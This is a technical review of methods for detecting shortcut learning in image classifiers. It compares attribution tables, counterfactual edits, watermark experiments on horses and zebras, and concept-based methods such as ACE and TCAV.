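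Results from other networks also suggest that diving has a shortcut. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024) used a version of BAR in which 1 per cent of the training photographs broke the usual pairing of action and place. An ordinary network trained on this version correctly classified 75 per cent of the climbing photographs in an unbiased test set, but only 53 per cent of the diving and 48 per cent of the throwing photographs. Those two actions may simply be harder to recognise. Still, a network that relies on rock to recognise climbing probably also relies on water to recognise diving.

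The near-empty list for diving therefore shows only that blurring single segments rarely changed the prediction. Replacing the water with something else would be a real test of whether the network relies on the water.

### Attributions on the same dataset

Hinns and Martens used BAR again in 2025, with SATs. They trained one network on the biased training set. For a second, less biased network with the same design, they added some of the test photographs to the training set and randomly cropped and flipped images. They then made six plots, one per network for each of climbing, diving and fishing, showing the seven segments with the highest mean attribution.

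The person had more influence in the less biased network for all three actions, while rock, water and sea generally had less. This would be expected if that network had learned more about the action and less about the place. But the person ranked first in only one of the six plots, and Hinns and Martens describe the person's influence for diving and fishing as relatively low even in the less biased network. They attribute this to the many photographs in its training set that still showed the usual environment.

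Water's high attribution is stronger evidence than it may seem, because ranking by the mean tends to favour small segments. Water fills much of a diving photograph and the diver may be quite small, yet the person ranked low.

The comparison between the two networks is less certain. It uses mean attributions, which can differ in scale between networks, as Pfau and colleagues found with ink. The second network also differed in having both new photographs and random cropping, and cropping alone could make a network less dependent on the background.

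The two methods disagree on diving. Attributions rank the person low and give the surroundings considerable influence, but blurring the surroundings hardly ever changed the prediction. This may be because blur is a weak edit, but only a stronger edit could confirm that the network relied on the water.

### Rowing boats on grass

Hinns and Martens used such an edit in a test on boats, with a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet. They looked only at segments that DETR had labelled "river" or "sea". They used the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 to replace the water with grass instead of blurring it.

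| Segment replaced with grass | Edits that changed the class | Share of all counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| River | 68.8% | 55.1% |
| Sea | 71.5% | 44.9% |

The sea has the higher success rate, but rivers account for more of the counterfactuals. The figures imply that DETR detected about 1.3 rivers for every sea.

Hinns and Martens call the class "rowing boat", but the standard ImageNet list of 1,000 classes has no such class. A caption in their appendix has "paddle boat", so the class was probably "paddle, boat paddle". This matters because any change of class counts, so a change from "paddle" to "canoe" would count as much as the change to "tub" in their published example, even though "canoe" is a sensible answer for many pictures with a paddle.

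The high rates are good evidence that the network's answer depends on what surrounds the boat. They don't show that it would generally fail without water, since sand or snow might have a smaller effect than grass. A boat on a lawn is also unusual, and the network may respond to the odd combination as well as to the missing water.

The image generator also made errors. In one photograph, it changed the faces of the people in the boat and added text on top of the grass. Hinns and Martens say that such errors are hard to detect automatically, though they were minimal when the segment was small and the generator had no prompt. In boat photographs, the water segment is usually large, and here the generator had a prompt. Replacing the water with newly generated water would have shown how often the infill process alone changes the predicted class.

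### Attribution and editing compared

Hinns and Martens argue that counterfactuals are always correct and faithful to the classifier, because the classifier does assign the edited image to another class. This is true of the edited image as a whole, but the item named in the table may not be what changed the prediction. If the generator replaces the river and also distorts three faces, the table counts the changed prediction under "river", even if the distorted faces caused it.

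Counting edits also misses some kinds of reliance. If a network can recognise climbing from either the rock or the climber's helmet, blurring just one of them doesn't change the prediction, so both get a count of zero. A complete saliency method would assign importance to at least one.

Editing several segments together would reveal this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A photograph with 12 segments needs 12 edits to test each segment alone, 66 to test every pair, or 4,095 to test every combination. Testing every combination for the 326 climbing photographs would take more than 1.3 million edited images. A SAT needs only one saliency map per photograph. In their paper on SATs, Hinns and Martens criticise their earlier method for the amount of computation it needs and for failing to explain some images. They add that simple edits such as blurring often work poorly with large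 modern image models.

Counting only changes of class also makes a CoF table a poorer measure of reliance. With two classes, an edit that reduces the probability of the predicted class from 0.99 to 0.51 is not counted, while one that reduces it from 0.51 to 0.49 is. Photographs near the boundary between classes can therefore dominate the table, and one photograph may contribute several counterfactuals. Hinns and Martens rightly regard such fragile images as worth investigating, but recording the change in probability as well would measure reliance better.

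Attributions have the opposite weakness, because a SAT gives every segment a number but tests none of them. The two methods can work together. For diving, the SAT would have identified water as a candidate, and infill could then have tested it.

### Better edits since 2024

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove suspected shortcuts such as cardiac pacemakers from chest X-rays. Many heart patients have a pacemaker, so a classifier can learn to diagnose disease from the device. In the paper's illustration, removing the pacemaker reduces the predicted probability of disease from 0.80 to 0.19. The paper measures this change in confidence, so an edit can count even if the diagnosis stays the same.

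Their method also limits accidental changes. It compares the generated image $\bar{x}$ with the original $x_0$, makes a mask $M$ of the pixels that differ most, and keeps the original everywhere else:

$$\bar{x}' = \bar{x} \cdot M + x_0 \cdot (1 - M).$$

In the boat test, copying back the original pixels outside the water mask would have preserved the faces, unless DETR had included them in the mask.

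To check that the measure tracks reliance, Weng and colleagues designed a test with three training sets, in which 100, 75 or 50 per cent of the diseased patients have the shortcut feature. If removing the feature has a stronger effect on networks trained on the more biased sets, the networks have learned the shortcut.

More recent methods often use general-purpose image models to make the edits. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a program that writes its own editing instructions, has a text-guided model change one aspect of an image, and checks the effect on the classifier's score. The program therefore isn't limited to a fixed list of segments.

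*SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) uses a ready-made Stable Diffusion 3 to search for an edit that changes the predicted class, so nobody has to train a generator for each kind of photograph. The search may find an adversarial edit, which changes the prediction without changing anything meaningful in the picture. To exclude such edits, the paper counts how often its edits also change the prediction of a smoothed version of the classifier, which is harder to fool.

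Edits can also change too much. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends that a counterfactual look realistic and ideally change only one concept. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports that fast methods often fail to do this. Some of their edits are too weak to see clearly, while others change a person's hair colour and gender together. If the prediction then changes, nobody can tell whether the classifier relied on hair colour or gender.

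An automatic check can catch some of these errors. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) edits photographs with FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, for example turning seagulls into pigeons. It then aligns the edited photograph with the original, outlines the target object with a segmentation model and measures whether the changes fall mostly inside the outline. This would flag a changed face in a boat photograph, but not an unwanted change to the target itself.

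### Subtracting a control

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, deal with the side effects of editing by subtracting the result of a control. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, and measured how far each model relied on the surrounding scene to decide whether an object was present. Suppose a photograph shows a keyboard and a mouse. They would erase the mouse, leave the keyboard and ask whether there is a mouse. A model that relies on the scene may say yes. For the control, they would ask about an unrelated absent object, such as a giraffe, in the same edited photograph. Reliance is the difference between the two error rates:

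$$R = P(\text{wrong after the misleading edit}) - P(\text{wrong in the control}).$$

If a model is wrong about the mouse 30 per cent of the time and about the giraffe 5 per cent of the time, its reliance on the scene is the difference, 0.25. The subtraction removes errors that come from general damage to the picture or from a tendency to answer yes. It doesn't remove errors caused by visible traces of the mouse, so Mohammad and Younis also tested two models with placebo edits. These changed the answers by about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

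A similar control would suit BAR. One could measure how often blurring the rock changes the predicted class, then subtract how often blurring an equally large area of other things changes it.

Mohammad and Younis also checked whether reliance measured on edited images predicts mistakes on ordinary ones, which CoF tables don't show. Across 18 models, reliance on the scene had a rank correlation of 0.78 with how often a model reported absent objects in unedited photographs, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. A separate measure, reliance on a word pasted into the image, predicted which models handwritten stickers would mislead, with a correlation of 0.93 across nine models that weren't used to design the measure.

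Reliance on the scene didn't predict as well on a set of web images chosen to provoke such mistakes. There, a model's general tendency to answer yes was a better predictor (0.70 against 0.59). Models that relied heavily on the scene also didn't tend to rely heavily on text, so you can't learn much about one shortcut by testing for another.

Edits can help remove a shortcut as well as detect it. Hinns and Martens suggested adding edited images to the training data. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) do this in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* by combining the foreground of one photograph with the background of another. Their method first needs rough foreground labels for a few hundred images. They report that it is very effective even when every training image follows the misleading pattern, as every climbing image in BAR's training set does.

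## Watermarked horses and zebras: how rare a shortcut the summaries can show

With BAR, nobody could be sure what the network had learned, so the disagreement between attributions and edits over diving was hard to settle. A researcher who plants a shortcut in the training data at least knows it is there, though not how strongly the network has learned it. Hinns and Martens did this in both of their papers with ImageNet photographs of horses and zebras, adding watermarks to zebras to test SATs and to horses to test CoF tables.

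### Watermarks on zebras

For the SAT experiment, Hinns and Martens placed each watermark in a random corner with a slight random shift. The text varied, but the colour and size stayed the same. They made several training sets, with the share of watermarked zebras ranging from 0 to 100 per cent, and trained a convolutional network on each. They then computed LRP-Z maps for watermarked test photographs. They used DINO-X to search these photographs for the same twelve parts as in the earlier zebra ranking, except that "watermark" replaced "neck".

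The tables seem to cover only zebras, since DINO-X found stripes in 213 of the 250 photographs. It found the watermark in 247. These are the mean ranks over the photographs in which DINO-X found each part:

| Zebra training photographs with a watermark | Mean rank of watermark | Mean rank of eyes | Place of watermark among the 12 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.50 | 3.84 | 11th |
| 10% | 9.74 | 3.91 | 12th |
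| 15% | 4.98 | 4.37 | 2nd |
| 20% | 3.88 | 4.22 | 1st |
| 25% | 2.27 | 4.68 | 1st |
| 50% | 1.92 | 5.56 | 1st |

The watermark stands out in the summaries once 15 per cent of the training photographs in one class have it, which is only 7.5 per cent of all training photographs. In the network trained with the watermark on 50 per cent of that class, its mean attribution was 0.0135, more than two and a half times that of the mane (0.0051).

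The threshold is less certain. The watermark jumped from last place to second between 10 and 15 per cent, with no sign of a gradual rise before. However, Hinns and Martens describe one network for each training set, and networks trained on the same photographs can differ by chance. Training several networks at each percentage would show whether the jump always comes at the same point.

It is also unclear whether the low rank at 10 per cent means that the network did not learn the shortcut, or that it did and the SAT failed to show it. Networks can pick up much rarer patterns. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) added small patterns to as few as one, three or five of the 60,000 MNIST training images, and concluded that networks do learn rare spurious correlations.

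### What the accuracy gap measures

Hinns and Martens also tested each network's accuracy on clean and watermarked versions of the test set. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until more than 25 per cent of the training zebras had a watermark. At 25 per cent, the gap between the two versions was 3.6 percentage points. As the share of watermarked zebras rose to 100 per cent, the gap grew to 50 points, while the watermark's mean rank only moved from about 2.3 to 1.5.

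A gap of 50 points is the largest possible here. Although the paper calls the second version "fully watermarked", its horses must have been clean, because a network that labelled every watermarked picture "zebra" still got them all right. The horses were therefore the same in both versions. Let $h$ be the share of horses that the network classifies correctly, $z_0$ the share of clean zebras and $z_1$ the share of watermarked zebras. With equal numbers of horses and zebras,

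$$\text{gap} = \frac{h + z_1}{2} - \frac{h + z_0}{2} = \frac{z_1 - z_0}{2}.$$

The gap can reach 50 points only if $z_1 = 1$ and $z_0 = 0$, meaning the network recognises every zebra with a watermark and none without one. It then labels all the clean photographs "horse" and gets half of them right.

Hinns and Martens conclude that this network had learned to use only the watermark. That is very likely, because when every training zebra has a watermark and no horse does, the watermark alone is enough to classify every training photograph correctly. However, a network that required both stripes and a watermark to classify an image as a zebra would produce the same gap. Testing the network on horses with added watermarks would distinguish these two possibilities, because only a network that used the watermark alone would classify them as zebras.

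The formula also shows that the accuracy gap is only half the watermark's effect on zebras. At 25 per cent, the gap was 3.6 points, so adding a watermark raised the share of zebras classified correctly by 7.2 points.

Hinns and Martens argue that SATs can reveal a shortcut before accuracy does. The SATs did so in this experiment, but the accuracy test was unlikely to show a weak shortcut because the watermark appeared only on zebras, where it supported the right answer. If a network already recognises 97 per cent of clean zebras, a watermark can add at most 3 points to that figure and 1.5 points to overall accuracy. On horses, the watermark would support the wrong answer, so it could change accuracy by much more.

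A similar experiment with cats and dogs supports this. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks on pictures in which 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a translucent logo. The area under the ROC curve was 0.92 on test pictures with the same pattern, 0.86 on pictures without logos, and 0.79 when the logo was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks' reliance on the logo was therefore clearer when logos were misleading than when they were absent.

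### A bright logo can score highly anyway

Clark and colleagues' main finding is a warning about attributions. They also trained networks on pictures without any logo, and on pictures where half of each class had the logo, so that it did not indicate which animal was shown. They then added the logo to every test picture and compared the average importance of the logo's pixels with the average for all pixels in the picture.

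With all five saliency methods tested, including two versions of LRP, the logo's pixels had roughly twice the average importance, while the same pixels were close to average when the logo was absent. This was true however the network had been trained, and the logo scored highest in networks trained on images without it. Whether the logo had been informative or uninformative in training explained at most 3 per cent of the variation in its importance.

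Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly respond to visually prominent features of the test picture. They repeated the experiment with the colour code reversed, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures looked the same, but with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε the logo now reduced the importance of its area instead of raising it.

In the SAT results, the watermark ranked eleventh in the network trained without watermarks and later rose to first place. The test photographs were the same each time, so the rise must have come from the training. If the watermark's prominence explained the results, it should have ranked high in every network.

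The two experiments may disagree because they average differently. Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of each pixel's score before averaging, while a SAT averages first. In a network that has learned nothing about watermarks, the watermark's letters may get a mixture of positive and negative scores, which would cancel in a SAT but add up in Clark and colleagues' measure. Once a network treats the watermark as evidence for "zebra", more of the letters' scores should have the same sign. Recalculating the SATs by taking absolute values before averaging would test this explanation.

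The comparison group also differs, because a SAT compares the watermark with eyes, manes and other parts of the animal, which may score well above the average pixel. Clark and colleagues didn't measure the cats and dogs separately, and accept that the animals may have scored as highly as the logo in some pictures.

The SAT experiment lacks one control, a network trained with watermarks on equal numbers of horses and zebras. If the watermark ranked low there too, its high rank in the other networks would be much better evidence that they rely on it. Hinns and Martens could also have reported how much adding a watermark to each test photograph changed the probability of "zebra". They already had both versions of every picture, and this measure would have shown changes too small to affect the accuracy.

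### Watermarks on horses

In the CoF experiment, Hinns and Martens put watermarks on 10 per cent of the horse photographs, which was 5 per cent of the whole training set. They chose a low percentage to imitate the source tag in PASCAL VOC. The network reached about 95 per cent accuracy on both training and test photographs, so ordinary testing did not reveal the shortcut.

DETR has no label for watermarks, so Hinns and Martens used Language Segment-Anything, which adds text prompts to the first SAM, and gave it the prompt "watermark" for every photograph. They replaced each watermark it found with generated infill and blurred the segments that DETR had found.

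They reported the number of photographs in which an edit changed the class as two fractions. One column below gives it as a fraction of all training photographs, and the other as a fraction of the photographs in which the segmentation model found the segment.

| Segment | Share of all photographs | Share of photographs with the segment |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 5.3% | 16.3% |
| Grass | 4.6% | 15% or less |
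| Horse | 2.9% | 15% or less |
| Watermark | 1.2% | 24.5% |
| Banner | 1% or less | 23.8% |
| Rock | 1% or less | 21.7% |

By the first measure, the watermark comes last of the seven segments that Hinns and Martens list (person, sky and fence are the other three). By the second, it comes first. The figures agree with each other, because the first measure is simply the second multiplied by how common the segment is:

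$$0.245 \times 0.05 \approx 0.012.$$

The same calculation implies that DETR found trees in about a third of the photographs. Blurring a tree changed the class less often than removing a watermark did, but trees were more than six times as common.

A SAT has the same problem. In the network trained with 50 per cent of zebras watermarked, the mane had a mean attribution of 0.0051 and DINO-X found it in 71 per cent of the test photographs, so its absolute value is about 0.0036. The watermark's value of 0.0135 would fall below the mane's if fewer than about 27 per cent of the test photographs were watermarked. Watermarking every test photograph therefore made the shortcut much easier to see than watermarking the same low percentage as in the training data would have.

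Dividing by the number of photographs that contain the segment is better for finding rare shortcuts, but dividing by the total number of photographs is more useful for estimating how many predictions a shortcut affects.

The 24.5 per cent is also good evidence that the network relied on the watermark, since infilling such a small area without a prompt should cause little damage. The network normally misclassified about one photograph in twenty, but removing the watermark changed its answer in about one in four. It probably didn't need to learn much about the other features of these horses, because the watermark was enough to classify them. Infilling an empty corner of other horse photographs would show how many of the changes came from the infill itself.

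The watermark's lead over the other segments is harder to interpret, because Hinns and Martens only blurred the others, and blurring is often a weaker edit than infilling. The order of the rates might change if every segment were edited the same way.

### Twenty-seven cases

Hinns and Martens also tabulated the corners where removing a watermark changed the class. The bottom left accounted for 29.6 per cent of these cases, the top left for 25.9, and the two right-hand corners for 22.2 each. They call the difference very small but suggest a slight skew to the left that deserves further analysis.

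The table doesn't give the number of cases. The percentages fit 8, 7, 6 and 6 out of 27, so the total is probably 27, although a multiple of 27 would also fit. If so, 15 cases were on the left and 12 on the right. If both sides were equally effective, a split at least this uneven would occur about 70 per cent of the time. With the same percentages, the difference between the sides would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if there were more than 300 cases.

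The number 27 also fits the main result, since 27 out of 110 is 24.5 per cent. If those 110 photographs were 5 per cent of the training set, the set had 2,200 photographs, and 27 of 2,200 is 1.2 per cent. However, according to the paper, 25 per cent of the images had watermarks in the experiment on position. That figure could be a slip, meant as the share of watermarks in each corner, or it could describe a separate experiment.

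If the total was 110, chance alone could move the watermark's figure of 24.5 per cent to anywhere between about 17 and 33 per cent. That range includes the figures for banner, rock and sand (21.2). The banner figure is consistent with 5 photographs out of 21, and one more change would have raised it to 28.6 per cent, above the watermark's.

Rates based on few photographs are unstable, so Hinns and Martens left out segments that appeared in fewer than 20. This cutoff also limits how rare a shortcut the table can show. In a set of 2,200 photographs, a watermark on fewer than 0.9 per cent of them would not appear in the table, even if removing it changed the class every time. The limit would be lower in a larger set, because 20 photographs would be a smaller percentage of it.

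### Asking for a watermark

In both experiments, Hinns and Martens detected the shortcut by measuring the influence of a feature they had planted and then asked the segmentation model to find. Someone checking an unfamiliar classifier wouldn't know to ask for a watermark.

Without that prompt, little might be visible in the SAT results. In the network trained with half of the zebras watermarked, the highest-ranked parts after the watermark were the mane, eyes and body. In the network trained without watermarks, they were the eyes, mane and body. The legs and hooves were the lowest-ranked animal parts in both. Without the watermark row, the two tables would look much the same, and both would suggest that the network recognises zebras sensibly.

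A CoF table made with DETR alone would probably have listed trees, grass and horses. DETR would have included the watermark in whatever lay behind it, such as grass or sky, or mislabelled it. Some of the "banner" segments may have been watermarks, though horse shows also have real banners. Hinns and Martens warn that blurring may not hide a watermark well enough, so its influence could have gone unnoticed even where DETR outlined the right area.

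An analyst can reduce the risk by always including common artefacts, such as watermarks, logos, borders and rulers, in the prompts. The analyst can also add a row for all pixels outside the named masks. A high total in that row would show that the list was missing something, although the mean could still be low because it would average a small watermark with a large background.

DINO-X can also choose the segments itself, without prompts, but Hinns and Martens didn't test whether it would pick out the watermarks that way.

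The self-directed editing program in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* also revises its hypotheses when its experiments contradict them. But if a watermark appeared on 5 per cent of the photographs, the program would still have to hypothesise that the classifier relies on it before it could test for that.

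## Police vans and basketball jerseys: finding recurring parts without naming them first

A table built from named segments can only show parts that someone named in advance. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which finds parts without naming them first. ACE cuts the photographs of a class into pieces, groups the pieces that the classifier represents similarly, and scores how much each group influences the prediction of that class. A person only has to look at the groups and say what they show.

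### From fifty photographs to a few groups

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to Inception-V3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, for 100 classes chosen at random. For each class, the procedure had five steps:

1. Cut each of 50 training photographs into superpixels three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces. The coarse pieces can contain whole objects, while the fine ones contain textures or small parts. This gives 145 pieces per photograph and 7,250 per class.
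2. Enlarge each piece to the size the network accepts, fill the rest of the frame with grey, and record the activations at one late layer.
3. Sort the pieces into 25 clusters by the distance between their activations, using k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres.
4. Keep the 40 pieces closest to the centre of each cluster and drop the others as outliers. Drop whole clusters that are too small or come from too few photographs.
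5. Score each remaining cluster with a method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV).

The choice of layer is a compromise, because earlier layers are better for comparing colours and textures and later ones for comparing objects.

### How TCAV scores a concept

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) designed TCAV, which predates ACE, for concepts that a person defines with example pictures, such as photographs of striped things. It trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of these examples from those of random pictures. The concept activation vector $v$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples.

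Let $f(x)$ be the activations of image $x$ at the chosen layer, and let $h_k$ be the rest of the network, which turns them into the score for class $k$. The sensitivity of the class score to the concept is the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\frac{h_k(f(x)+\epsilon v) - h_k(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f(x))\cdot v.$$

If $S(x)$ is positive, a tiny step towards the concept raises the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this is true:

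$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of class images with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of class images}}.$$

In an invented example, a layer has only two numbers per image. Pieces showing wheels have average activations of (4, 1), and random pictures have (1, 5). The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract the averages, which gives (3, −4). This vector has length 5, so $v$ = (0.6, −0.8). Five photographs of police vans then give these sensitivities:

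| Photograph | Gradient of the "police van" score | Sensitivity to wheels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0.4 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| 3 | (0.5, −1) | 1.1 |
| 4 | (3, 2) | 0.2 |
| 5 | (1, 2) | −1.0 |

Four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. A score near 0.5 suggests that the concept has no consistent effect, and a score near 0 suggests that it counts against the class. The score depends only on the signs, so if the four positive values were a hundred times smaller, it would still be 0.8, although the average sensitivity would be negative.

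Even a random set of pictures produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5.

TCAV tests something between attribution and reliance. It measures how the class score responds to an infinitesimal change in the activations rather than in the picture. A high score for wheels doesn't show that the network would fail to recognise a van without them. Because TCAV uses plain gradients, it doesn't count a photograph as positive when the evidence from wheels is already so strong that more would make no difference to the class score.

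Wu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Global Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Concept Attribution*, object that a gradient describes the network only near one image, so combining gradients from individual images may miss what the class has in common. They instead search for a single pattern that changes the prediction for every image of the class when subtracted from it, then record which of the network's feature detectors weaken.

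Kim and colleagues tested TCAV where they had a good idea of the right answer. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed roughly how much it used the caption. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores matched this. For cucumbers, the networks used the picture more when the captions were less reliable, and the TCAV score for the picture rose too. Fifty people who were shown saliency maps instead correctly picked whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

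TCAV also gives some reason to doubt the low rank of zebra stripes in the SAT. Kim and colleagues found that "striped" had a higher score for zebras than "dotted" or "zigzagged" in two networks. These networks were different from the one used for the SAT, and the comparison covers only textures, but the result is consistent with the suspicion that averaging over a large mask had made the stripes look unimportant.

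### Jerseys ahead of the ball

For police vans, the most important groups that ACE found in Inception-V3 included the tyres and the police logo. Ghorbani and colleagues report that asphalt wasn't important, although it appeared in almost every photograph of the class, so the ranking doesn't just reflect how often something appears.

For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked through 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. A network could therefore do well on this class by recognising jerseys, even though the label refers to the ball. For carousels, the lights were more important than the seats.

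TCAV counts only the sign of each effect, so "more important" here means only that a small step towards jerseys raised the "basketball" score in a larger share of photographs than a small step towards the ball did. The ball could still have the larger effect in each photograph.

ACE is less suited to the facial features that came first for Chihuahuas. The animal concepts that Ghorbani and colleagues discuss are mainly surface patterns, such as the skin of lionfish, zebras and king snakes, along with the lionfish's spines. The appendix lists a face among the discovered concepts, but it is human. The small size of facial features is a likely obstacle. Inception-V3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so when ACE cuts one into 80 pieces, the average piece has about 1,100 pixels. An eye of 100 pixels would usually share its piece with a lot of fur.

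### Do the groups make sense, and does the network need them?

Ghorbani and colleagues first tested whether people could see what the pieces in a group had in common. Thirty participants had to find the image that didn't belong in each set of six. They were right 99 per cent of the time for ACE's groups and 97 per cent for hand-labelled concepts.

In a second test, participants saw four pieces from one group and four random pieces from the same class, and picked out the group correctly in about 96 per cent of cases. They also described the group in one word. On average, 56 per cent chose the most common word or a synonym, and 77 per cent chose one of the two most common. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". They clearly saw the same thing, but a table with a row for "person" would suggest something different from one with a row for "face". People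 therefore still have to decide what to call the groups after ACE has found them.

The other tests changed the images, so they come closer to measuring what the network relies on. Ghorbani and colleagues took 1,000 validation images from the same 100 classes, cut them into pieces, and assigned each piece to the most similar concept. Removing the five most important concepts made the network misclassify more than 80 per cent of the images it had previously got right. The network reached roughly 80 per cent of its original accuracy when they kept only those five.

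This is good evidence that the top five concepts together contain most of what the network uses, but weaker evidence for any one of them. A coarse piece covers about 7 per cent of a photograph, and one concept may include several pieces, so removing five concepts could remove most of the object. Ghorbani and colleagues also removed concepts in random order for comparison, which controls for the number of concepts removed but not for their area.

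They also pasted pieces of the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image, making 100 such images for each class. The network classified more than 80 per cent of these images correctly for 20 classes, and over 40 per cent for more than half of the classes. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1 per cent of the time (the paper's figure of 0.001 per cent appears to be a mistake). Jerseys seemed to be enough for the network to predict "basketball", and zebra skin enough for it to predict "zebra".

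For these classes, the network evidently doesn't need the parts to be sensibly arranged. But it might recognise an ordinary basketball photograph just as well from the ball and the hoop. Replacing the jerseys with plain shirts would test whether the network relies on the jerseys.

### What drops out with position

When ACE clusters pieces by activation, their position doesn't affect the grouping, mainly because the second step cuts out each piece and enlarges it to fill the frame. The network then receives no information about where the piece was, so a jersey on the left and one on the right can join the same cluster, unlike the MNIST digits that SpRAy separated by corner. Size also matters less. In one class, ACE grouped two car windows together although one was twice as big as the other.

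The cost is that a feature has to be common to survive. With 50 photographs, ACE keeps a cluster if it meets any of these conditions:

- its pieces come from more than 25 photographs
- its pieces come from at least 13 photographs, and there are more than 50 of them
- it has more than 100 pieces

(These counts must refer to the clusters before ACE trims them to 40 pieces, or the last two conditions could never apply.)

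The source tag on a fifth of the PASCAL VOC horse photographs would probably not have qualified as a recurring part. A random sample of 50 photographs would contain about ten tags, and each would have to yield more than ten pieces, which is a lot for one line of text. The sample would have about a 19 per cent chance of containing 13 or more tags, but even with 13, each would have to yield about four pieces. A watermark on 3 per cent of photographs would appear only once or twice in the sample.

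Collecting more photographs wouldn't solve this, because all three thresholds rise with the size of the sample. An analyst could lower the thresholds, but they remove accidental groups, such as many pieces of the same grass from a single police van photograph, and ACE can't distinguish those groups from a rare shortcut.

The groups also depend on the classifier, because ACE measures distances in its activations. They can therefore reveal distinctions in the network that people wouldn't make. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network really treats them differently or whether they should be a single "ocean" concept. Conversely, if the network's activations for jerseys and other bright cloth are very similar, both will end up in one group, and a person may name it after whichever is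 more obvious.

Some groups made no sense to people, but Ghorbani and colleagues report that none of these was among the five most important for any of the 100 classes. Enlarging the pieces also introduces errors, because a stretched fragment on a grey background looks unlike anything in the training data.

### Other examples, other directions

A TCAV score depends on the pictures that define the concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured this dependence for a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They took 32 concepts labelled in both the ADE20k and Pascal image collections and learned a vector for each concept from each collection.

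If the collection made no difference, the two vectors for "ceiling" would point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. Unrelated directions have a similarity of about 0. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock", and it averaged about 0.08 over all 32 concepts. Both sets of vectors separated pictures with the concept from those without it quite well (the average areas under the ROC curve were 0.92 and 0.88), so poor learning doesn't explain the low similarity.

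The explanations also changed. A simpler method based on correlations explained the scene "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when it used ADE20k, and by plaything and road when it used Pascal. For TCAV itself, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors rather than the final scores. But two quite different directions could give similar scores if the class score rose along both.

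Their main advice is to take examples from a collection similar to the network's training data. ACE already does this, since its pieces come from training photographs of the class it explains. But this makes each concept specific to its class. The "wheel" concept from police vans may have a different direction from the "wheel" concept from fire engines, so comparing their scores would be risky.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also argue for short lists. In their study of 125 people, participants recognised 72 per cent of the concepts present in an image when they had to check eight, but only 57 per cent when they had to check 32. Most preferred explanations with 32 concepts or fewer. ACE has at most 25 clusters per class, which is within that limit.

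A TCAV direction can also contain more than the concept it is named after. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues showed this in *Explaining Explainability* (2024), using artificial pictures of coloured and patterned shapes. In one version of the training data, only triangles could be red. A network trained on it recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it almost certainly wasn't relying on colour. Yet "red" had a high TCAV score for striped triangles, because the directions for "red" and "triangle" were similar.

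Jerseys may have the same problem, because in photographs of basketball they nearly always appear with players, and often with bare arms and a court. The "jersey" direction could include some of each, and these could account for part of its high score. Kim and colleagues offer a partial remedy: learning the direction from two similar sets of pictures instead of one set and random pictures. For example, a direction learned by contrasting players in jerseys with players in plain shirts would be closer to the jersey itself.

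Nicolson and colleagues found that when all the examples of a concept were on one side of the frame, the vector responded mainly to that side, so the examples can make the vector depend on position. They also found that results can differ between layers. In a ResNet-50, TCAV at the penultimate layer suggested that stripes count towards "tiger" and "leopard", while TCAV at earlier layers suggested no effect. They recommend repeating TCAV at several layers and checking which concepts have similar vectors.

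*Probing the Probes* (2025) also found that scores depend strongly on the layer, and warns that a vector can separate examples accurately without representing the intended concept. However, the TCAV score for "dog" was clearly high for ImageNet's dog breeds and close to 50 per cent for most other classes. This suggests that TCAV can pick out a broad concept reliably enough, even if finer comparisons are less certain.

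### Steadier scores

Results also vary with the choice of random pictures, even when the concept examples stay the same. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that an analyst might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove, under mild assumptions, that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures, so using ten times as many pictures cuts the variance to a tenth.

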